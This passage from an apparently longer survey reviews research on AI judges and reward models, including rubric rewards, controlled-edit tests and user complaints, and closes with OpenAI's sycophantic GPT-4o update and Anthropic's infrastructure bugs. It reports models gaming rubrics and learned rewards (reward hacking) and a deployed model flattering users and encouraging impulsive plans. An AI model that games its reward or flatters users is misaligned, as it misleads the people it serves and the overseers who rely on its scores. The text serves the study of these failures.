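Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that has goals of its own and behaves well during training so that its developers won't change them. Their experiments provide no evidence of such goals. Here o3-mini is more like a student who guesses correctly on a multiple-choice test and then makes up an explanation.

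### Training on verdicts alone and on verdicts with reasons

The team also tested whether judges give worse reasons when training rewards only their verdicts. They trained some judges on verdicts alone and others with a reward that multiplies two scores:

reward = score for reasons × score for verdict.

The verdict scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The score for reasons depends on how many human reasons the judge matches and how early the matches appear in its list. At each match, the program calculates what share of the list so far has matched. It adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. o3 matched three of the four human reasons, which would score 0.75 if the matches came first in its list, but about 0.48 if an irrelevant reason came before them.

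The scores are multiplied, so a right verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing. The other team's formula is less strict and gives a lucky guess most of the reward. Neither team gives credit for reasons when the verdict is wrong.

The table shows how many human reasons a judge recovered before and after training.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
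| Verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. The share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. The reasons also became vaguer, for instance mentioning a logical error in code without its location. Finding the exact error takes work, and a reward based only on the verdict gives no extra credit for it. When the reward also covered reasons, one-sided praise almost disappeared. But in creative writing, a new kind of task for the judge, it recovered only slightly more of the human reasons than before training, so most of what it learned about giving reasons didn't carry over.

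During training, the two methods earned almost the same reward for verdicts, but the judges differed more on new tests. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors without being misled by style, and JudgeBench uses difficult questions with answers that can be checked.

| Judge | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
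| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

This resembles the problem with labels when the more accurate response is always the longer one. The reasons provide some of the training information that verdicts alone leave out.

Verdicts from the judge that had learned from reasons were also more useful for training another model. On a creative writing test, a model trained with that judge scored 69.1 percent, while one trained with the larger verdict-only judge scored 62.0 percent. On difficult general requests, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that writing tasks benefited more because they often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a careless judge overlooks.

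Rewarding the judge for its reasons but not its verdicts failed because it learned to give reasons that matched people's, then chose a response those reasons didn't support. A judge can therefore get either its reasons or its verdict right without getting the other right.

### Whether people know their own reasons

Both studies treat people's stated reasons as the standard, but people may be wrong about why they prefer something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behavior by working out what would plausibly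 have caused it, much as an observer would.

Experiments on choice blindness go further, because they get people to explain choices they didn't make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed participants two photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26 percent of the swaps. Some gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had picked wore none. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues found that shoppers noticed no more than a third of similar swaps of jams or teas.

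People who compare AI responses could make the same mistake. Someone might have preferred the second set of ads because it looked tidier, then searched for a respectable reason and noticed the missing product name. In that case, o3-mini's comments on labels and emoji, which score zero, would be closer to the real cause than o3's comments. A judge with high rationale consistency may have learned how people justify their choices instead of what drives them.

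Training on stated reasons still improved results, including on JudgeBench, where the right verdict depends on which answer is correct rather than on preference. People's reasons must therefore contain useful information about the responses, whether or not those reasons caused the preference. For example, the first set of ads really does omit the product name, and a judge that learns to check for such things will catch the same fault elsewhere. Unlike the identical stockings, two AI responses usually have real differences for people to report. Wang, Liu and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that people compare responses more carefully when they have to give reasons, which may make their explanations match their choices more closely.

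This reply works better for errors than for matters of taste. Suppose a user rejects an email because its tone reminds them of a former boss, but says the email is too formal. A judge trained on the stated reason may learn the wrong lesson. Creative writing improved after training on reasons, but AI judges commonly score tests of creative writing, and their preferences may differ from people's.

The experiments also don't show that the reasons had to come from the people who made the choices. Researchers could test this by giving one judge those people's reasons and another judge equally specific reasons from people who saw only the responses and the verdicts. If the two judges did equally well, the benefit would come from pointing out faults that can be checked, and it would matter little whether people can explain their own preferences.

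### Verdicts that models still get wrong

Judges also need reliable verdicts, which are much harder to get in some fields than in others. On HelpSteer3, o3 picked the preferred response 83 percent of the time. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models a more difficult task, judging which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time.

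Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

They needed this filtering because the experts often disagreed. Before discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed on 53 percent of comparisons, barely more than chance. Exchanging reasons didn't raise overall agreement, and it was 49 percent afterwards. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement was 59 percent before discussion and 68 percent after, although these figures rest on only 76 and 65 comparisons. The discussions showed that some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others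 arose because somebody had misread a proposal.

The models scored from about 41 to 60 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points each, so only Fable 5 beat chance, and only narrowly. It scored 48 percent when it reasoned briefly and 60 percent when it reasoned as long as it could. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

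The models' written justifications helped to locate one of their weaknesses. Each proposal answered a research question, and the instructions told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well it did so. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42 percent of the models' justifications suggested that how well they answered it had driven the verdict. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. This is better evidence than the justifications alone because it shows that the suspected cause affected the verdicts, but there were only 18 such pairs.

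A reader who commented on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The reader estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 used little text to reason and couldn't search the web. More time might improve both the labels and the models' verdicts.

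## Reward models tested by controlled edits and by the models they train

Editing one feature of a response is a better test of what affects a judge's verdict than asking the judge for its reasons, which it may have made up afterwards. The test also works on ordinary reward models, which give no reasons. For example, if a reward model gives an email 6.0 points, and 6.8 after someone adds only a polite closing line, the closing line caused the increase.

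### Accurate predictions from the wrong feature

A reward model can predict preferences almost perfectly and still be wrong about their cause. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They wrote a true reward function for each of three tasks, used it to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements, and trained a small neural network to predict the labels. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

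| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front. The learned reward depended on how far forward the spoon was, when it should have depended on the spoon's distance from the mouth. Moving the spoon forward reduces that distance only until it reaches the mouth, but the learned reward kept rising past that point, so the robot had an incentive to move the spoon behind the patient's head.

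The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the training data, high joint speed was correlated with slightly higher reward, but there were no examples of spinning this fast. The learned reward gave the spinning robot 45.0 points and the successful one 3.4, so the spinning robot did well at the task as the learned reward defined it. Removing irrelevant features such as joint speed from the reward model's input helped with reaching. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the reward model had learned the wrong relationship between that position and reward.

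These were small networks with no prior knowledge of spoons or patients, and a language model would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the experiment shows why accuracy on new pairs similar to the training pairs is weak evidence of a reward model's quality. In one comparison, reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy produced worse behavior than models with 98.5 percent.

### Rewriting a response twice

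Comparing a reward model's average scores for long and short responses doesn't show whether it favors length, because the long responses may also be more accurate. A language model can be asked to lengthen the short responses and change nothing else, but it usually changes other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with these side effects by rewriting each response twice.

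They tested the method on a question with a known answer, which was whether a reward model for film reviews cares if a review starts with a vowel. It presumably doesn't. To make the test harder, they added typos only to reviews that did start with a vowel. For one of these, the procedure went as follows:

1. The original begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The reward model gives it −7.6.
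2. GPT-4o rewrites it to start with a consonant ("Great to see some") and also corrects the typos, although nobody asked it to. The score rises to −5.6.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the new version to start with a vowel again ("It was great"). The typos stay corrected, and the score is still −5.6.

Comparing the first two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by 2 points. Comparing the last two gives a difference of zero, because neither has typos. For a second review, which started with a consonant and had no typos, the same comparison gave −0.1. RATE averages these differences over many reviews. As the researchers added more typos, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the estimates from simple averages and single rewrites became less accurate.

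RATE works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and affect the score independently of the feature under study. These conditions may not hold for length. If a rewriter adds examples whenever it lengthens a response and removes them when it shortens one, RATE will count the value of the examples as an effect of length.

RATE found that length had a much smaller effect on leading reward models of the time than simple averages suggested. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of how researchers measured it. One reward model built to reduce that bias improved less than it seemed to, and may have started to penalize complexity instead. A developer who trusted the averages could have worked on the wrong fault.

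Controlled edits still have side effects in newer tests. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compares AI reviewers' ratings of scientific papers before and after rewrites that change how the papers present their novelty, evidence or scope. Among papers first rated 3 or lower, the rewrites raised GPT-5.5's ratings by 0.4 to 0.8 points and those of the smaller GPT-5 mini by 1 to 2.5. But GPT-5.5's ratings rose by almost the same amount whether the rewrite was in a positive or a negative direction, so the direction explains little of the increase. The rewriting may have improved the prose in general. Some of the first ratings were also probably low by chance and would tend to rise on any second reading.

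### Scores that barely depend on the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, made larger edits. They studied reward models that estimate whether a math solution is correct. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The researchers then removed or swapped part of the reward model's input and had it pick again. The table gives average accuracy over four problem sets, for a strong math model with 16 solutions per problem and a weak general model with eight.

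| What the reward model saw | Strong model (Qwen, 7 billion parameters) | Weak model (Llama, 1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no choice) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

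The reward model kept most of its usefulness when the question was removed from its input. Xu and colleagues infer that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is internally consistent. This would matter for a student who misreads the £80 problem and takes 10 percent off the raised price. The working, 80 × 1.25 = 100 and 100 − 10 = 90, contains no error, so a grader needs the question to see that the answer is wrong.

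The paper's title overstates these results, though. For the weak model, removing the question reduced the reward model's 10.4-point gain by 3 points. Supplying the wrong question eliminated the gain, so the reward model does compare the question with the solution when it has both. Solutions also tend to repeat the numbers in the question, so deleting the question doesn't remove all the information in it. For the strong model, even a perfect reward model might have added little more, and the differences are small enough that chance could account for several of them.

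### Training pairs that separate the features

These mistakes come from features that occur together in the training data. *RRM* (2024) points out that if the preferred response is the longer one 80 percent of the time, a reward model can reach 80 percent accuracy just by measuring length.

Imperfect correlation doesn't always solve the problem, even with plenty of data. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates people who care only about a response's content. The simulated reward model has an exact measure of length but only a noisy measure of content, and it gives length a weight of about 0.53. This weight best predicts people's choices, because longer responses in the simulation tend to have better content, so length makes up for some of the noise. It becomes a mistake when somebody pads a response to raise its score, since the added length doesn't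 make people prefer the response.

Developers can respond by adding pairs in which the features come apart. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome, which creates two kinds of pair:

- **Pairs that differ in something that matters.** A language model lists the qualities that matter for a request, such as accuracy, and rewrites a response to be better or worse on one of them. The better version gets the label "preferred".
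- **Pairs that differ only in things that don't matter.** The method takes two existing responses, attaches them to an unrelated request, and labels them a tie.

For example, it might attach two drafts of an email to a request for a soup recipe. One draft is longer and ends politely, but neither is useful as a recipe, so the reward model should score them equally. Nobody has to suspect beforehand that polite endings mislead the reward model. This helps because no one can list every feature that might influence a score, but the method still relies on a language model to name the qualities that matter.

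A reward model could learn to ignore closing lines only when both responses are irrelevant, and still reward them in all other cases. The results suggest that what it learns applies at least partly to those other cases, since Crome did better with both kinds of pair than with the first kind alone. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two responses directly. The middle column shows results for the method from *RRM*, which also adds artificial pairs.

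| Part of the test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of edit that change a response's wording or layout but not its meaning. However, when the reward model scored each response separately, the average advantage over RRM shrank to 2 points, and accuracy on difficult chat fell from 69.2 to 65.8 percent. Srivastava and colleagues used the reward models to choose among finished responses and did not train a language model on their scores.

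### Rewards built from stated criteria

Developers can also write down in advance what a good response needs. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. A judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria.

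An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Suppose the rubric for the shortened email says that it must keep the meeting date (essential), stay under 100 words (important) and end politely (optional). A short, polite draft without the date scores (0.7 + 0.3) ÷ 2.0 = 0.5. A long, abrupt draft with the date scores 1.0 ÷ 2.0, which is also 0.5. The judge found different faults in the two drafts, but the training algorithm receives the same number for both. Rubrics can improve verdicts, but they don't by themselves show the language model what to fix.

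Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model scored 23.9 percent when the judge only rated each response during training. Letting the judge also see a reference answer raised the score to 31.7 percent, and giving it rubrics written without a reference answer helped about as much, with a score of 32.0 percent. Combining the two, by basing the rubrics on reference answers, raised the score to 35.9 percent.

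HealthBench may favor models trained on rubrics, since it uses rubrics itself. But in a separate experiment, rubric training also beat direct ratings on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7 percent in relative terms. Criteria specific to each question worked better than a fixed list with items such as "response is concise." *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which combining rubric rewards with checkable answers worked better than using either alone.

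### How models exploit a rubric

A language model trained on a rubric can exploit the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). To measure the judge's mistakes, they asked three stronger models whether the response met the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit.

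With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training on medical questions. With a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, giving credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or was merely on the right topic.

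A more accurate judge couldn't fix the rubric's omissions. The three stronger models compared medical answers from the original model with those from the model trained using the more accurate judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

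The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9 percent for avoiding a fault. A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence for this explanation is correlational. They could test it by adding criteria against padding and false claims and retraining. The judgments without a rubric also came from AI models, which may be biased against long answers.

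They also measured how much more probable a model's answers became when it could see the rubric. This gap always stopped closing within 100 training steps of the point where true quality stopped improving, whereas the weak judge's scores kept rising to the end. The gap is enough to decide when to stop training, even though it doesn't show which criteria the model is exploiting.

Two other 2026 papers try to prevent the exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the language model's training target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant a known bias in the judge and observe when the language model begins to exploit it. This extends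 the controlled edit from single responses to the whole training process, because the researchers planted the bias and so know the cause of any failure that follows.

### When a more accurate reward model trains a worse model

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the most accurate reward model can be one of the worst to train on. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses, while training also depends on how far apart it scores them.

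Suppose a language model tends to write three drafts whose true quality is 2, 5 and 8. One reward model scores them 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, and another scores them 2, 8 and 7. The first ranks every pair correctly and the second gets one of the three pairs wrong. But training makes a response more or less likely according to how far its score is from the average. Training with the first reward model therefore changes the language model very little, while training with the second quickly stops it from writing the worst draft. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't always fix this, since the reward model may already give very different scores to responses that this language model hardly ever writes.

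Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the cube root of the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. In experiments that used another reward model in place of human judgment, they built a perfectly accurate reward model with little variance. A language model improved more slowly when trained with it than with reward models that ranked only about 60 to 66 percent of its responses correctly.

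The result applies mainly to early training. In longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and true quality could then decline as the language model exploited their errors. The result also gives little support to the idea that reward models need to explain their verdicts, because the accurate reward model's scores were too close together, and written reasons wouldn't have changed that.

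The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, in which a reward model has to find the one good response among four, and compared scores on it with performance in two later uses. The scores were a good guide to how well reward models chose the best of 16 responses, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. For training, the test mostly helped to identify bad reward models. Those that scored from about 50 to 69 percent produced similarly good language models, as long as they came from the same model family as the language model being trained and had learned from similar requests. Otherwise, results dropped sharply, even for some of the top scorers. Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that among the best reward models, a higher score on the original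 RewardBench went with worse results after training.

### Choosing a response and training on a score

Predicting preferences may be enough for choosing among responses, because only the ranking matters. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for this purpose. The candidates also come from a language model that has not adapted to the reward model. If the language model's longer drafts are usually more accurate, a reward model that scores only length will usually pick a good draft.

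Training removes this protection. Suppose that once in 100,000 attempts, a language model writes a long, empty response that the reward model wrongly gives a high score. The chance of finding one among 16 candidates is about 0.016 percent. But if one appears during training, its high score makes the language model more likely to write others like it, and it may eventually write them all the time. *RubricArmor* cites research from 2023 in which training past a certain point on a learned reward lowered the score from a better reward model.

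The difference is partly one of degree, because a large enough set of candidates can also lead a reward model to pick a bad response, as it did with the judge trained only on verdicts. In the Crome experiments, the advantage over ordinary training grew with the number of candidates. With four candidates, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28 percent of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 14 percent. With 32, the figures were 45 and 22 percent. The advantage grew partly because the two reward models picked the same or equally good responses less often from a larger set.

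### The case for plain preference prediction

Preference labels without reasons attached have nevertheless produced large improvements. Malik and colleagues started with a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. Training it directly on preference pairs raised the average to 60.3, a larger gain than most refinements in this field have produced, and the best run with a separate reward model scored higher still.

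Reward models that give only a number can also judge better than models that can write out their reasons. On RewardBench 2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5, though both are far larger general-purpose models used as judges. Gemini did much better in math, scoring 89.8 to the reward model's 77.6, probably because it could work out the answers. These are 2025 models, and the order may have changed since.

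Defenders can also cite Crome, where varied pairs supplied causal information. Its labels contain no reasons and its reward model never explains a score, but the pairs show which differences matter. Tien and colleagues likewise recommend covering more situations and asking people further rounds of questions. If a few recorded movements had taken the spoon behind the patient's head, ordinary preference labels could have corrected the reward.

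Developers can get such variety by collecting new labels as the language model changes. Once it starts to pad its responses, people will compare padded and unpadded versions, and their choices will show that padding has no value. Nobody has to predict or explain the fault. Razin and colleagues found some support for using the language model's own responses this way. Reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on those of the model in training tended to train that model poorly and to cause reward hacking.

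New labels help only with faults that the labelers notice. If a language model learns to add false claims that sound expert, labelers may prefer those responses, and each new round of labels will then make the problem worse.

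## Failures noticed and investigated in deployed AI systems

Users of a released model find faults that paid labelers missed, and many complain in the conversation itself, with messages such as "That's not it." Companies can collect huge numbers of these messages without asking anyone to label anything, so it matters how much these messages reveal about what went wrong.

### Complaints in ordinary conversations

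Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people go to compare models. WildChat comes from people who used GPT models for free in return for sharing their conversations. The researchers read 108 conversations in full and sorted the user messages that followed the first request. Besides praise and messages without feedback, they distinguished four kinds of complaint:

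- The user repeats or rephrases the request.
- The user says the response is wrong but not how to correct it.
- The user says the response is wrong and how to correct it.
- The user asks for information that the response left out.

Users explicitly say how to fix a response only when they add a correction. A request for missing information shows what the response left out, and a rephrased request can show what the model misunderstood, such as when a user explains that by "house" they meant an apartment.

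The table shows how many messages contained feedback of any kind, nearly all of it negative in the later messages.

| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

These counts probably overstate how often users complain. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had picked out examples of feedback. Satisfied users may also leave sooner, which would make dissatisfied users more common in long conversations. The paper's figures also don't agree with each other. Its average scores for automatic detection on the same conversations can be correct only if about three-quarters of the messages contained no feedback.

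Recognizing a complaint is easier than identifying what kind it is. Two of the researchers independently labeled about half of the conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.74 when they separated praise, complaints and everything else, and 0.60 when they also named the kind of complaint. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, missed 64 percent of the feedback in full conversations, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged as feedback contained none.

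### Whether training on complaints helps

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, sometimes showing it the complaint, and trained two older models on these new answers. For comparison, they also trained the models on new answers to randomly chosen requests, and on the original answers marked only as praised or criticized. The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench questions are short, while WildBench questions come from real users and are about five times as long.

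| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, praised or criticized | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticized requests | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

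Much of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, which is why random requests did so well. Using the complaint gave the best results on short questions, but on long ones it did worst of the three sets of new answers. With LMSYS data, it helped Vicuna but not Mistral on the short questions.

A complaint may add a requirement that wasn't in the original request, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the first message with a vegan recipe learns to guess at a requirement most users don't have. Liu and colleagues suggest that such training makes models less likely to closely follow clear instructions, which are common in WildBench.

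Praise can be misleading too. In LMSYS, the requests that drew praise were less specific and of lower quality than random ones. The researchers read them and found that many came from users who were trying to get around a model's safety training and praised it when it complied. Training on that praise would reward the model for complying.

### How much a complaint has to say

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the pasta example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that complaints are more useful than Liu and colleagues' results suggest. When they had a model filter out complaints that reflected one user's wishes, it kept 47.9 percent as relevant to anyone who asked the same question.

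In their main experiment, they took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and math, and had a model insert one of four kinds of fault into each. In one example, the model removed the condition from an instruction to delete inactive users from a database, so the instruction would delete every user. A reviser then tried to improve the answer with either no feedback or one of three levels of feedback. For the database example, the three messages might be "this is wrong", "this deletes every user" and "delete only the inactive users".

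| Feedback | Faults fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Faults fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The experiment compares detection and explanation on the same task, which few studies of self-correction do. For both models, being told only that something was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of full instructions. Naming the problem gave about half of the benefit for Qwen and about 70 percent for Gemini. Some smaller differences could be due to chance, because the researchers tested the two weaker kinds of message on only 400 answers per model. Every answer contained a fault, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would ruin a right answer after a mistaken complaint.

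Gemini fixed most of the planted faults without any feedback. On 1,000 real complaints, which concern faults that a model made and did not catch, feedback raised the share resolved from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen. These figures are less certain, because the AI judge that decided whether a complaint was resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators (0.24 on the same scale, against 0.81 for the planted faults).

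### Improvements that an AI judge overlooks

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between revisions written with and without feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote both revisions, the judge preferred the one without feedback in 37.8 percent of cases and the one with feedback in 27.2 percent, and called the rest ties. These results were partly reasonable, because both revisions had often fixed the fault.

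The researchers therefore looked only at pairs in which the revision with feedback had fixed the planted fault and the other had not. The judge picked the fixed answer in 54.6 percent of Gemini's pairs and 80.9 percent of Qwen's. But when the fault was the only difference between two answers, the judge had chosen the original over the faulty one at least 96 percent of the time. The revisions differed in many other ways, and the judge seems to have given too much weight to style.

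Models were also worse at judging repairs they couldn't make themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the fixed answer 87.7 percent of the time for faults it could fix unaided and 72.2 percent of the time for faults it needed feedback to fix. A model that checks its own revisions is therefore likely to miss some improvements that a user's complaint made possible.

This could explain part of Liu and colleagues' result, because they used a reward model to compare answers and GPT-4 to score the trained models. In their direct comparison on LMSYS, answers that used the complaint won against answers that didn't 19 percent of the time when the reward model was given just the original request, and 48 percent when it was also given the complaint. But better judging wouldn't solve the problem with the vegan pasta, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers without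 training a model on the feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A rating button provides even less information than a written complaint, since a thumbs-down comes with no reason. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is also ambiguous, since a user may give one for a correct answer or a flattering one.

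One published account concerns an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Accounts like this one can show that people notice failures they can't explain and how a company eventually found an explanation, but not how often this happens, because companies choose which cases to publish and can't report failures that nobody noticed.

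Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. However, some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for a launch measured it.

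OpenAI decided that users' positive reactions outweighed the testers' unease. It began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear the model was behaving badly. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

The testers were worried about the update even though its measurements looked good. OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to them, and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the measurements look good. This may well be a sensible policy, but one case is weak evidence for it. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar concerns about updates that turned out to be harmless, so we can't calculate how many good updates the policy would delay.

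The case is stronger evidence against relying on predicted preferences alone. A reward model that perfectly predicted the choices of the users in the A/B test would presumably also have scored the update higher than the previous version.

### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI removed the fault before fully diagnosing it, because it still had the earlier version of the model. Restoring that version made the model's behavior more balanced, which showed that the cause lay somewhere in the update. But the update contained several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data.

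OpenAI's explanation became more detailed within days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, announced changes to training and system prompts. A passage quoted in a forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called the first account "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) welcomed the second as much more thorough.

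In the second account, OpenAI tentatively attributed the failure to a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI knew that it had added the reward, but only conjectured that the reward contributed to the failure: it called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It was even less sure about memory, which made sycophancy worse in some conversations but perhaps not in general.

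To test the explanation, OpenAI could have trained versions of the model that each left out one or two of the changes. If removing the ratings removed most of the sycophancy, the ratings would be a cause. If removing any one of several changes was enough, the failure would have depended on their combination. The second account reports no such experiment, so the explanation is less certain than the fact that the update caused the problem. It is still plausible, especially since other research has found that reward models learn to favor features that merely accompany good answers.

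### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation in performance. The users were right that something was wrong, but neither their complaints nor Anthropic's evaluations identified the cause.

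The company eventually found three bugs in the systems that run its models and deliver their answers. The Decoder describes their effects:

- Some requests went to the wrong servers.
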